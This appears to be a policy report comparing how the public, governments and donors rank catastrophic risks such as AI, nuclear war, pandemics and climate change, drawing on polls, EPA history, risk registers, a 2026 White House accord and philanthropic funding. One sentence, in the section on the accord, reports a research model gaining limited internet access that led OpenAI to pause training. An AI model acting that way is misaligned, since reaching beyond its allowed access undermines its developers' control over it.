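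AI may be rising as a priority, though. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in early 2026 but had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue.

### How firmly people hold these views

One explanation is that people can easily tell a pollster that extinction is "likely" without holding a settled belief about it. The probabilities people give for extinction are unreliable, since they differ widely between question formats.

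The most detailed evidence comes from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), which reports five studies run between 2022 and 2024, four in the United States and one in China. All the American participants came from Prolific. The studies covered extinction from any cause, so they apply to AI only indirectly.

In the first study, 185 Americans gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction within 100 years. They said the chance would have to be 30%, again at the median, for extinction to become society's highest priority. In China, the medians were 15% and 40%. About 71% of the Americans set a threshold above their own estimate, which suggests that people think extinction is possible but not likely enough to come first.

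But 63% of the same Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general". At least 34% of them (63% plus 71%, minus 100%) must therefore have called reducing the risk the top priority and also given numbers that implied it was not.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. The comparison was meant to make the much larger scale of human extinction more obvious. It lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but barely changed how participants divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five ordinary issues, such as healthcare and education.

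The other experiment, with 568 people, taught half of them to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. The lesson lasted 10 to 15 minutes and used the example of an unlikely volcanic eruption that was still worth preparing for. It did not change people's thresholds or priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. The lesson gave them no new information about that chance, so their original estimates were probably not firm beliefs.

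Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed and may not depend much on how likely they think extinction is. That would fit *The Argument*'s poll, in which believing extinction likely made so little difference. However, the control groups in the two experiments averaged +0.54 and −0.68 on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the ordinary issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). That difference is far larger than the effect of either experiment, so priorities may also depend on who answers and which questions come first.

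### Distant dangers

People may also expect extinction to be a long way off. *The Argument*'s question, as Jain describes it, gave no deadline. A voter who expects AI to end humanity in 300 years can reasonably care more about this year's grocery bills. When Rethink Priorities set deadlines in 2023, more than twice as many Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years as within ten.

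Timing can't be the whole explanation, because many Americans expected a nuclear war soon and few made national security a top issue.

### Whether anything can be done

Few people seem to think that nobody can prevent extinction, a belief that would give them little reason to vote on it. In the first of the studies by Coleman and colleagues, 92% said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. In a later one, 67% leaned towards the view that society could reduce it meaningfully this century.

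People do see themselves as less able to reduce the risk than governments or companies. Participants rated how much different actors could reduce it if they wanted to, on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave governments an average of 5.8, companies 4.9 and typical citizens 3.0. This is a weak reason to ignore extinction at an election, since citizens can influence governments by voting. It would be a stronger reason if voters saw no candidate who would act, which may be the case, since Americans trust neither party to rein in AI.

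Coleman and colleagues point out that people may accept that the risk of AI extinction can be reduced but doubt that anyone can work out how. A promise to reduce that risk is harder to judge than a promise to lower drug prices.

### Everyday problems

When people have to choose, they usually put everyday problems first. In March 2024, Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by how important it was for society to prioritise them.

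| Issue | Average rank (1 is most important) |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.6 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.8 |
| Improving education | 3.5 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.2 |
| Improving law and order | 5.1 |
| Reducing the risk of human extinction | 5.3 |
| Improving transportation | 5.9 |
| Reducing the risk of car crashes | 6.7 |

Participants disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about any of the other seven. The standard deviation of its ranks was 2.7, compared with about 2.3 if people had placed it at random. Many participants must therefore have put extinction near the top or the bottom, and fewer in the middle, so its sixth place reflects the average of two groups more than the view of a typical person.

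Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives. In their poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to it was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended the right in 2022. Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI a top issue.

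This account is plausible for jobs, because people can see the damage begin and change their minds. It is less reassuring for extinction, because nobody would be left to vote differently afterwards. A smaller disaster might change people's minds too, but COVID-19 made Britons keener on planning for pandemics without making many more of them expect one to end humanity.

### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

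People might also give extinction a low priority because they don't see it as much worse than other disasters. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It has three outcomes:

- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

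Nearly everyone agrees that no catastrophe (A) is better than one that kills 80% of people (B), and that human extinction (C) is worst. Parfit thought the difference between B and C was greater than the difference between A and B, and he expected most people to disagree. Judged by deaths alone, the difference between A and B is four times as large, because C kills only another 20% of people. But humanity could recover from B, whereas C would also prevent every future generation from existing.

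Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 Britons and 855 Americans the question, randomly assigning each person one of five versions. The table shows how many considered extinction uniquely bad, meaning that they thought the difference between B and C was greater than the difference between A and B. It leaves out the minority who did not rank A best and C worst.

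| Version | Britons | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a near-perfect future | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterility versions were meant to make people focus less on the victims. Both made extinction stand out more, though the sterility version's effect on Americans could have been due to chance. The reminder had about as large an effect, which suggests that many people had not been thinking about the long term at all. The last version had the largest effect, but it described a future without war, crime or sadness, so it is weak evidence of how people value the future they expect.

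People who work on or campaign about these risks have very different views. Of 28 people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause, 24 considered extinction uniquely bad in the original version. People may take up the cause because they hold that view, or they may adopt the view from others who share it.

These results don't explain well why voters put the cost of living first. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so even someone who cares only about those deaths has an enormous reason to prevent it.

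They may do more to explain how people rank AI against nuclear war. In 2022, superforecasters rated AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but less likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who considers extinction only slightly worse than a war that kills most people may reasonably give priority to the threat that is more likely to cause any catastrophe.

In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that the average participant thought funding work to reduce the risk of extinction was somewhat more important than funding areas such as education and healthcare. This conflicts with the ranking of eight issues in the later survey by Coleman and colleagues. The survey by Schubert and colleagues was about extinction throughout, which may have made participants think about it more than they usually would.

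### What decided votes in November 2026

The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states for the 2026 midterms (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). About four in ten called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

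Other election polling makes AI look much more important. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. This fits with the 6% in *The Argument*'s poll, because a voter can have many major factors but only two top issues.

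The 56% also combines AI with data centres, which people can oppose without fearing AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which large majorities opposed a data centre in their community. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) attributes the opposition to concerns about electricity rates, water and jobs. A November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, described in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, found that views depended most on whether people expected a data centre to make their area better or worse to live in. Its designer, Stephen Ansolabehere, said Americans judge data centres much as they judge other large industrial projects.

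A polling experiment in Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) supports this. In April 2026, 55% of voters opposed building data centres across the country when the question mentioned AI, and 51% did when it did not. Fear of AI may matter more than this four-point difference suggests, since many voters already knew what the new data centres were for. But opposition had risen from 14% to 53% in 13 months, while fear of extinction had not risen comparably.

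In these polls, a voter who expects to lose work to AI could choose "jobs and the economy" or "cost of living" from the list of issues instead of AI. The low figures for AI therefore probably understate how much voters care about its economic effects. They are less likely to understate concern about extinction, which fits few of the other items.

Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victory. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits it to growing anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Hiscott and Hendrycks call its influence on the congressional elections unclear, but note that a group backing candidates who favour AI and data centre regulation won all six races it spent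 money on. Those wins are weak evidence of AI's influence, because such groups can choose races their candidates are likely to win anyway.

The exit polls described by CBS News give some support to Hashim's view. Most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A Republican could vote for a ballot measure restricting data centres without giving up anything else the party offered, and Hashim says more than 30 such measures passed.

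## Do governments regulate according to these rankings?

Governments don't regulate catastrophic risks in the order that experts or the public rank them. The clearest test comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose efforts in the 1980s matched public concern better than they matched its own staff's ranking. Official comparisons that include AI mostly avoid ranking it, and none seems to have led to rules for AI developers. In autumn 2026 AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, but public alarm was probably only one of the causes.

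### How opinion can become regulation

Officials can work on only a few problems at a time, and political scientists call the process that decides which ones get attention agenda-setting. News coverage and campaigns influence it. Elections add pressure, because politicians may fear losing votes over an issue even if few voters call it their top priority.

*Reducing Risk* (1990), a report by the EPA's outside scientific advisers, describes how the public took its concerns about pollution to Congress, Congress passed a law to deal with each problem, and the EPA carried out the laws.

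Other routes depend less on the public. Many governments keep a risk register, an official list of dangers to plan for, often scored for likelihood and impact. They also take advice from specialists, who may warn of dangers most voters have never heard of.

People who see a high risk don't always prepare for it. Willis and colleagues cite research that attributes this to competing motives, a lack of money or people's views about who is responsible.

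### How EPA staff ranked 31 problems

In 1986 Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, asked its staff to compare the environmental problems the agency might tackle. About 75 managers and experts worked on the study for nine months and published it in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*. Morgenstern (1987), who then headed the agency's policy analysis office, explains the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*.

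The staff divided the agency's field into 31 problems and assessed each for four types of risk: cancer, other harm to health, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials and poor visibility. They ranked the problems separately for each type and did not try to combine the four rankings. They considered only the risk that remained under existing controls.

Much of the ranking was informed guesswork. The EPA had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants but little or none on hundreds or even thousands of others. The staff had to judge whether those 30 were the worst or only a small part of the problem. Some problems also overlapped. Chemicals that leaked from a waste site into a well, for instance, could count as a waste problem or a drinking water problem. Even so, the participants were confident that the large differences in their rankings were real.

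No problem ranked high for all four types of risk or low for all four. Global warming ranked high for ecological and welfare damage but low for health, while the reverse was true of indoor radon, a radioactive gas.

The agency compared these results with public opinion, using polls the Roper Organization conducted between 1984 and 1986. The table shows some of the largest mismatches. It combines Morgenstern's account with the rankings in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987).

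| Problem | Staff's view of the remaining risk | Public concern, of 15 problems | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | 1st (chemical waste disposal) | High |
| Pesticides on food | High overall | 7th | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | 6th | Low |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | 10th | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | 11th | Low |
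| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare | 15th | Low |

The EPA's efforts matched the public's ranking better than its staff's. The agency worked hard on waste sites, which the public ranked first, and did little about the problems the public ranked last. But both rankings placed outdoor air pollution high, and the staff also ranked water pollution, the public's second choice, high for ecological and welfare damage.

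### Whether public concern caused the match

The match does not prove that public opinion set the agency's priorities. Congress created Superfund, the programme to clean up abandoned waste sites, in 1980, several years before these polls. News about contaminated neighbourhoods could have caused both the law and the concern, and the programme may then have kept waste sites in the news. GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, also notes that the public and staff rankings are not directly comparable because they came from different kinds of questions.

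Still, EPA officials described the same chain of causes. Morgenstern wrote that laws largely determined what the agency did. It administered nine major statutes, many with detailed goals and deadlines, and lacked the staff and budget to meet them all. When it missed a deadline, Congress did not accept the excuse that something else was more important, and homeowners near a waste site did not accept the explanation that other sites were worse.

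The public also had some reason to worry about waste. Frederick Allen, a member of the EPA task force, argued in EPA Journal that the staff and the public had answered different questions. The staff estimated total harm to the country and deliberately ignored whether people had chosen to face a risk, could control it or were used to it. Relatively few people lived near enough to a waste site to suffer direct harm, so the national total was modest, but those people could face a serious risk they had not agreed to take.

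The Roper polls suggest that many people understood this. While 76% called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" environmental problem, only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to home to threaten their own health.

Low effort on a high-ranked problem isn't always a mistake, because the staff ranked the risks without considering how much it would cost to reduce each one, or whether it could be reduced at all. And some problems, such as industrial water pollution, ranked low because the agency had already worked hard on them. Morgenstern did not think this explained the low ranking of waste, where the risk seemed low even without a long history of controls.

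Global warming is the closest parallel to AI in the study. Experts ranked it much higher than the public did. Allen thought the public ranked it lower because its effects were far in the future, it had no single culprit and few people knew about it. Allen expected concern to rise as more people learned about it, and it is now near the top of most public rankings. If AI follows the same path, its current position in the public's list may be a poor guide to its position in ten years.

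### What the advisers recommended in 1990

Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the staff's work. The board formed a committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers, who confirmed the general finding that laws and resources reflected public perceptions more than scientific assessments. According to GAO, the committee declined to rank the risks to human health.

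The committee made ten recommendations. The most important was that the EPA should focus on the best opportunities to reduce risk. These may not be the largest risks, because a smaller one may be much easier to reduce. The committee also wanted the agency to give ecological damage as much weight as damage to human health, to prevent pollution instead of cleaning it up, and to use market incentives as well as rules. It recommended that the agency set priorities by risk in its planning and budgets, as far as the law allowed.

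Another recommendation was to improve public understanding of environmental risks. If the public shared the experts' ranking, Congress would have less reason to pass laws that conflicted with it.

Congress did not reorganise environmental law around these ideas. GAO proposed that Congress consider relative risk when funding the agency and study whether a single environmental law could replace the many separate ones. The Senate passed a bill that would have set up a commission to study the laws, but the House did not act on its own version. GAO eventually closed the funding recommendation as "not implemented" and commented that Congress could never finish meeting that goal.

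Part of the difficulty was political. At a GAO symposium in 1990, the lawyer for a House committee reminded participants that Congress has to respond to what the public considers serious. EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987) was also used in a separate dispute between supporters and opponents of cost-benefit tests for all environmental rules. The ranking began as a guide to where the agency should do more, but it could then be used to argue that the agency should do less.

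### The US assessment of global catastrophic risk

Congress tried a broader comparison in December 2022 with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The Senate's original bill would have created a committee of government agencies to identify the risks, according to *Senate Report 117-254*. The final law instead required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment.

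U.S. law required a report to Congress within a year and another every ten years. Each must include expert estimates of total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The law's examples of threats include nuclear war, severe pandemics and threats from "emerging technologies", but it does not name AI.

RAND's 2024 assessment explicitly covers AI but does not give the six threats a single ranking. Willis and colleagues chose not to compare them by probability because several had too little evidence for a trustworthy estimate, even from a structured survey of experts. They also thought the threats arise in such different ways that a single number for each would be more misleading than informative. Even for nuclear war, a much older danger than AI, published estimates of the chance this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%.

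Willis and colleagues instead asked the same questions about every threat and considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. The last two cover an AI catastrophe that kills relatively few people. They chose these categories partly because research had found that people care about more than the number of deaths. The EPA's staff had left out most such considerations.

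The assessment found that the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change appeared to be increasing, while those from supervolcanoes and asteroids were stable or falling. It could not quantify the increase for AI. Its possible measures include human oversight of AI decisions in high-risk fields, the ability to undo changes to an AI system, and a pause in AI development until developers have safety protocols. It lists no measures for recovering from an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows what form one would take.

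The recommendations are more cautious than these options. Willis and colleagues advise governments to fund research where the evidence is poor, and to develop plans once it is good enough. Under this advice, governments would mainly fund research on AI, however large the danger might be.

The law was never likely to lead to AI regulation. Under the U.S. Code, it gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. Its main practical requirement is a strategy for keeping civilians alive after a catastrophe, which officials must then test in an exercise. Planners must assume that several kinds of critical infrastructure have failed and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. Such a strategy could help after an AI disaster but would not prevent one.

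### Risk registers and intelligence assessments

The UK's National Risk Register uses a clearer scale, placing emergencies on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. In the 2023 edition, a pandemic was in the highest category for impact, with a 5–25% chance of occurring within the period assessed. The government classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous challenge rather than a sudden emergency, and gave it no score on the grid. In 2025 the government moved its chronic risks into a separate publication.

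This is reasonable for gradual harms such as job losses, but less suitable for a sudden loss of control. It also makes it impossible to tell whether officials consider AI more or less dangerous than a pandemic. The register did not prompt Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, since the government had announced the summit two months before publishing the register.

The US intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment does not rate threats on a scale. The March 2025 edition grouped them mainly by adversary, first criminal and terrorist groups, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The agencies discussed AI largely as something rivals might use, and judged that China wanted to overtake the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. The assessment informs Congress and does not recommend policies.

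| Official comparison | Position of AI | Scale | Decision about AI that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND assessment, 2024 | One of six threats, in no overall order | Four kinds of harm, quality of evidence, likelihood where possible | No regulation |
| UK National Risk Register, 2023 | A chronic risk, outside the main grid | Likelihood and impact, but not for AI | None clearly due to the register |
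| US Annual Threat Assessment, 2025 | Mostly part of the threat from rival states | None | None clearly due to the assessment |

None of the three ranks AI above or below nuclear war, so a government could not use any of them to regulate threats in order of danger.

### The White House accord

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar surveyed 24 American experts in early 2025 for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026). The results suggested that the US government was unlikely to take comprehensive action on catastrophic AI risks soon.

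On 29 September 2026, after a month of public warnings from AI insiders, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported the first firm dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

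Binding rules are still only proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. Anthropic had privately circulated a weaker draft bill in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), that bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim thinks the Democrats' victory in the midterms made strong legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

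### Whether public alarm caused the accord

The accord's timing is consistent with a response to public alarm. The Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity took place two weeks before it. The midterms were five weeks after it, so the president had a reason to show voters that he was doing something.

But the accord gave the public much less than it wanted. Most people in the September Quinnipiac poll wanted mandatory safety standards, and the accord required nothing. Its first deadlines concerned safety teams, audits and internal controls, but Americans' more common worries about AI, such as jobs and privacy, would have called for different measures.

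The level of concern cannot explain the date either, because general concern about AI had barely changed since 2023. Something else must have changed by September 2026, even if it was only how much attention politicians paid to that concern.

Company lobbying could explain why the accord was voluntary. Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all publicly backed slower development, and a voluntary agreement let their companies respond without legal penalties if they fell short. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's later proposal for legislation "regulatory capture". However, executives might also have asked for action because they or their staff were worried. More than 1,100 AI company employees had called in July for government support for ways to pace AI development.

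The commitments match security incidents more closely than they match the polls. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause was still in force when the companies signed the accord. Auditors and internal controls are an obvious response to a company losing track of its own systems, but there is no evidence that this incident, rather than the wider debate, persuaded the White House.

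Competition with China explains why the accord is limited better than it explains why the accord exists. Officials who fear falling behind have a reason to prefer voluntary commitments to binding rules, but little reason to slow American companies at all. The argument from competition may be weakening, though too late to have influenced the accord. China's economic planning agency announced in November that the country would speed up its AI legislation and set safety standards, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

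Several of these explanations could also be true at once. Insiders' warnings may have alarmed the public, given companies a reason to ask for an agreement and made officials take the incidents more seriously. Knowing when officials drafted each part of the commitments would help to separate the explanations. If most of the text existed before September, public alarm that month could have affected the signing date but little else.

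### Rules for nuclear, biological and climate risks

The older threats have treaties, but these vary greatly in strength.

| Threat | Main international agreement | Checks on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons |
| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 | No international inspectors |
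| Climate change | Paris Agreement, adopted in 2015 | Countries report progress towards targets they set themselves, with no penalty for missing them |
| AI | No global treaty on catastrophic risks | No international inspectors; the European Union has its own law |

Of these risks, governments control nuclear weapons most strictly and AI least, which looks like the public's order. It doesn't match the superforecasters' order for extinction in 2022, which put AI first. The survey rankings cannot explain the nuclear controls, which are decades older than any of the surveys.

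Practical differences between nuclear and biological weapons explain more. A nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can measure. Countries that already had nuclear weapons also had a strong interest in stopping others from getting them. A laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a biological weapon, and companies worry that inspectors might reveal commercial secrets. Negotiators worked for years on an inspection system for biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

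AI shares features with both. Anyone can copy a finished model as easily as any other file, which makes it as hard to track as a pathogen. But training the most advanced models takes huge data centres that inspectors could find.

A high rank doesn't guarantee that the rules limiting a risk will last. In August 2025, Americans chose nuclear war more often than any other risk as a likely cause of human extinction. Six months later, New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired.

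### Why regulation lags behind or runs ahead

Lawmakers often wait for visible damage before they regulate. The EPA's advisers noted that Congress usually passed environmental laws once the harm was obvious, such as smog over cities or declining numbers of bald eagles. An AI catastrophe might happen without any visible damage beforehand.

Governments can also regulate a technology before many voters worry about it. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, a year in which AI ranked 29th of 32 risks in the Munich index for the G7. The proposal was mainly about product safety and people's rights, not a response to fear of extinction. Similarly, American officials issued safety guidelines for recombinant DNA in 1976, before the technique had harmed anyone.

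Experts may rank a risk low because existing rules have kept the remaining danger small, as Morgenstern suggested about industrial water pollution. If a government relaxed those rules because the risk ranked low, the danger could return.

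## Does money follow the rankings?

Philanthropic spending on catastrophic risks doesn't follow the public's ranking. The public picks nuclear war most often as a likely cause of human extinction, but of the main threats, donors give least to preventing it. They give more to reducing risks from AI than to any other threat except climate change. Their spending is closer to the experts' ranking, but donors also consider how much good an extra dollar would do.

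### What each threat receives

| Threat | Philanthropy | What the philanthropic figure counts | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | $11.7–18.4 billion in 2024 | Worldwide giving to limit warming | No agreed total |
| AI | About $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | AI safety grants by 13 funders, with some double counting | No reliable total |
| Pathogens | Over $150 million by September 2026 | One funder's biosecurity grants | No agreed total |
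| Nuclear weapons | $27.2 million in 2021 | Giving on nuclear issues | About $105 billion in 2025, but for the weapons themselves |

The climate figure, which includes individual donors, comes from ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) and equals about 2.1% of all philanthropic giving. Foundations alone gave $6 billion, more than double their 2020 total, according to ClimateWorks' *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*. Ordinary heatwaves and floods do enough damage to justify much of this giving, even if climate change could never cause a global catastrophe.

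The AI figure adds up the estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which come to about $570 million for 2025. Some money may be counted twice because some funders pass money to others on the list, and at least one estimate includes other causes. The total leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. More than half of the total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its AI safety funding for 2025 at $351 million, while Manifund gets $409 million by including a fund for catastrophic risks in general.

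Government spending on AI safety is harder to add up. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that it overtook philanthropic spending around 2023, as Britain, Canada and others set up national institutes. Donors may now be spending more than governments again, given how fast their spending has grown.

The figure for pathogens covers only Coefficient Giving, so total philanthropic spending is higher. Governments spend far more on vaccines, laboratories and disease monitoring, but it is hard to say how much of that spending helps prevent a pandemic that could kill a tenth of humanity.

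The nuclear figure is the oldest and weakest. It comes from a database of peace and security grants and is quoted in a forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*. Governments spend far more on the weapons themselves. The nine nuclear powers increased that spending by 19%, or $16.8 billion, in 2025, according to campaigners cited in Global Village Space's *US spends more on nukes than rest of world combined*. That implies a total of about $105 billion. Supporters of nuclear deterrence think this money helps to prevent war, while many disarmament campaigners think it makes war more dangerous, so counting it as spending on risk reduction would mean taking a side.

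### Spending beside the rankings

The next table compares the order of philanthropic funding with YouGov's August 2025 poll on extinction and the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts for 2100.

| Threat | Philanthropic funding | American public: extinction | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1st | 2nd | not ranked | not ranked |
| AI | 2nd | 4th | 2nd | 1st |
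| Pathogens | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd |
| Nuclear weapons | 4th | 1st | 1st | 2nd |

If climate change is left out, the donors' order is the reverse of the public's. It is closer to the superforecasters' order for extinction, since both put AI first, but unlike the superforecasters, donors put pathogens above nuclear weapons.

The gaps in funding are also much larger than the gaps in the forecasts. Even for extinction, the superforecasters' estimate for AI was only about five times the one for nuclear weapons, while donors seem to give dozens of times as much to work on AI risk as to work on nuclear risk, although the figures are from different years. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will research how to make AI systems pursue their developers' aims. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, the largest remaining nuclear funder, says it has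 given about as much to nuclear security in four decades (more than $160 million, before adjusting for inflation).

### Why a smaller risk can deserve the next dollar

Donors influenced by effective altruism often compare causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness. One version of the method gives each a number:

- Scale is the number of expected deaths the threat would cause.
- Tractability is the percentage of the risk that a 1% increase in spending would remove.
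- Neglectedness is the percentage by which a donation would increase spending on the problem.

Multiplying the three gives the expected deaths the donation would prevent. Suppose a donor with $10 million must choose between two threats, P and Q. The numbers are invented, and a 1% increase in spending removes 0.01% of the risk for either threat.

| | Threat P | Threat Q |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 40 million | 10 million |
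| Current spending | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Increase from an extra $10 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share of the risk removed | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths prevented | 400 | 10,000 |

Threat P is four times as large as threat Q, but the donation prevents 25 times as many deaths if it goes to Q, because so few people have already funded work on Q.

This advantage shrinks as Q's budget grows. If tractability stays the same, Q remains the better choice until its budget reaches $2.5 billion, a quarter of P's. The size of a risk therefore still helps determine how large its budget should eventually become.

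The result also depends on tractability, which is usually the hardest of the three to estimate. If a 1% increase in spending on Q removed only 0.0004% of the risk, the two donations would do equal good. A problem may be neglected because earlier donors tried to solve it and failed.

How neglected a risk is also depends on whose money we count. Nuclear risk looks extremely neglected if we count only philanthropy, but less so if we include government spending on the diplomats, inspectors and military officers who work to prevent a nuclear war.

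By this formula, the tripling of AI safety funding between 2025 and 2026 would cut the value of the next dollar to about a third of what it was, other things being equal. But they may not be equal, because Coefficient Giving now expects powerful AI sooner than it used to and sees more promising projects than people to carry them out.

### What the main donors prioritise

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a similar method, which tries to move money toward causes with better returns until the last dollar spent on each cause does about the same amount of good. The letter adds that bigger budgets require more attention to creating new organisations, since the best grants often go to projects that would not have started without a funder's help.

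| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

AI received five to seven times as much money as biosecurity in each year. Both budgets grew at least fivefold in two years, so AI's growth did not take money from work on pathogens. The two causes also overlap. Coefficient Giving's *Request for proposals biosecurity* (2026) lists viruses engineered with AI tools among the biggest biological threats.

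The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed, leans further towards AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of the fund's roughly $34 million went to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, the careers advice group 80,000 Hours compared its own list of top problems with YouGov's 2023 poll. The group's top two were AI and catastrophic pandemics, both of which ranked below nuclear weapons in the poll. It attributed the difference partly to how neglected each problem is, but it also disagreed with the public about the dangers themselves. It considered climate change unlikely to cause extinction, and cited an estimate of about one in a million for asteroids.

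Other funders focus on different risks. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions and asteroids. It has no general category for loss of control over AI, the danger that most concerns many AI safety donors.

### Why MacArthur stopped funding nuclear work

Grants from the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, are one test of whether money follows perceived danger. The foundation had given $460 million to nuclear security over three decades when it began a new programme in 2015, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. By 2020 the programme had spent $100 million, mainly on efforts to end the production of material for nuclear weapons and to protect the treaties and institutions that limit those weapons.

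An outside evaluation in 2020 found that the grants had helped keep diplomatic channels open and contributed to small reductions in nuclear material. But the evaluators saw no "line-of-sight" to the programme's main goals, which were a stronger system of nuclear controls by 2025 or an agreement on weapons material by 2030. MacArthur announced its withdrawal in 2021 and spent a final $30 million by 2023.

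MacArthur ended its nuclear security funding because of how much progress it judged more grants could make. It did not claim that the danger had fallen, and its own account describes multiple nuclear detonations as an existential threat. In Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, the managing director, Valerie Chang, also explained that the programme had always had a time limit and a midpoint review.

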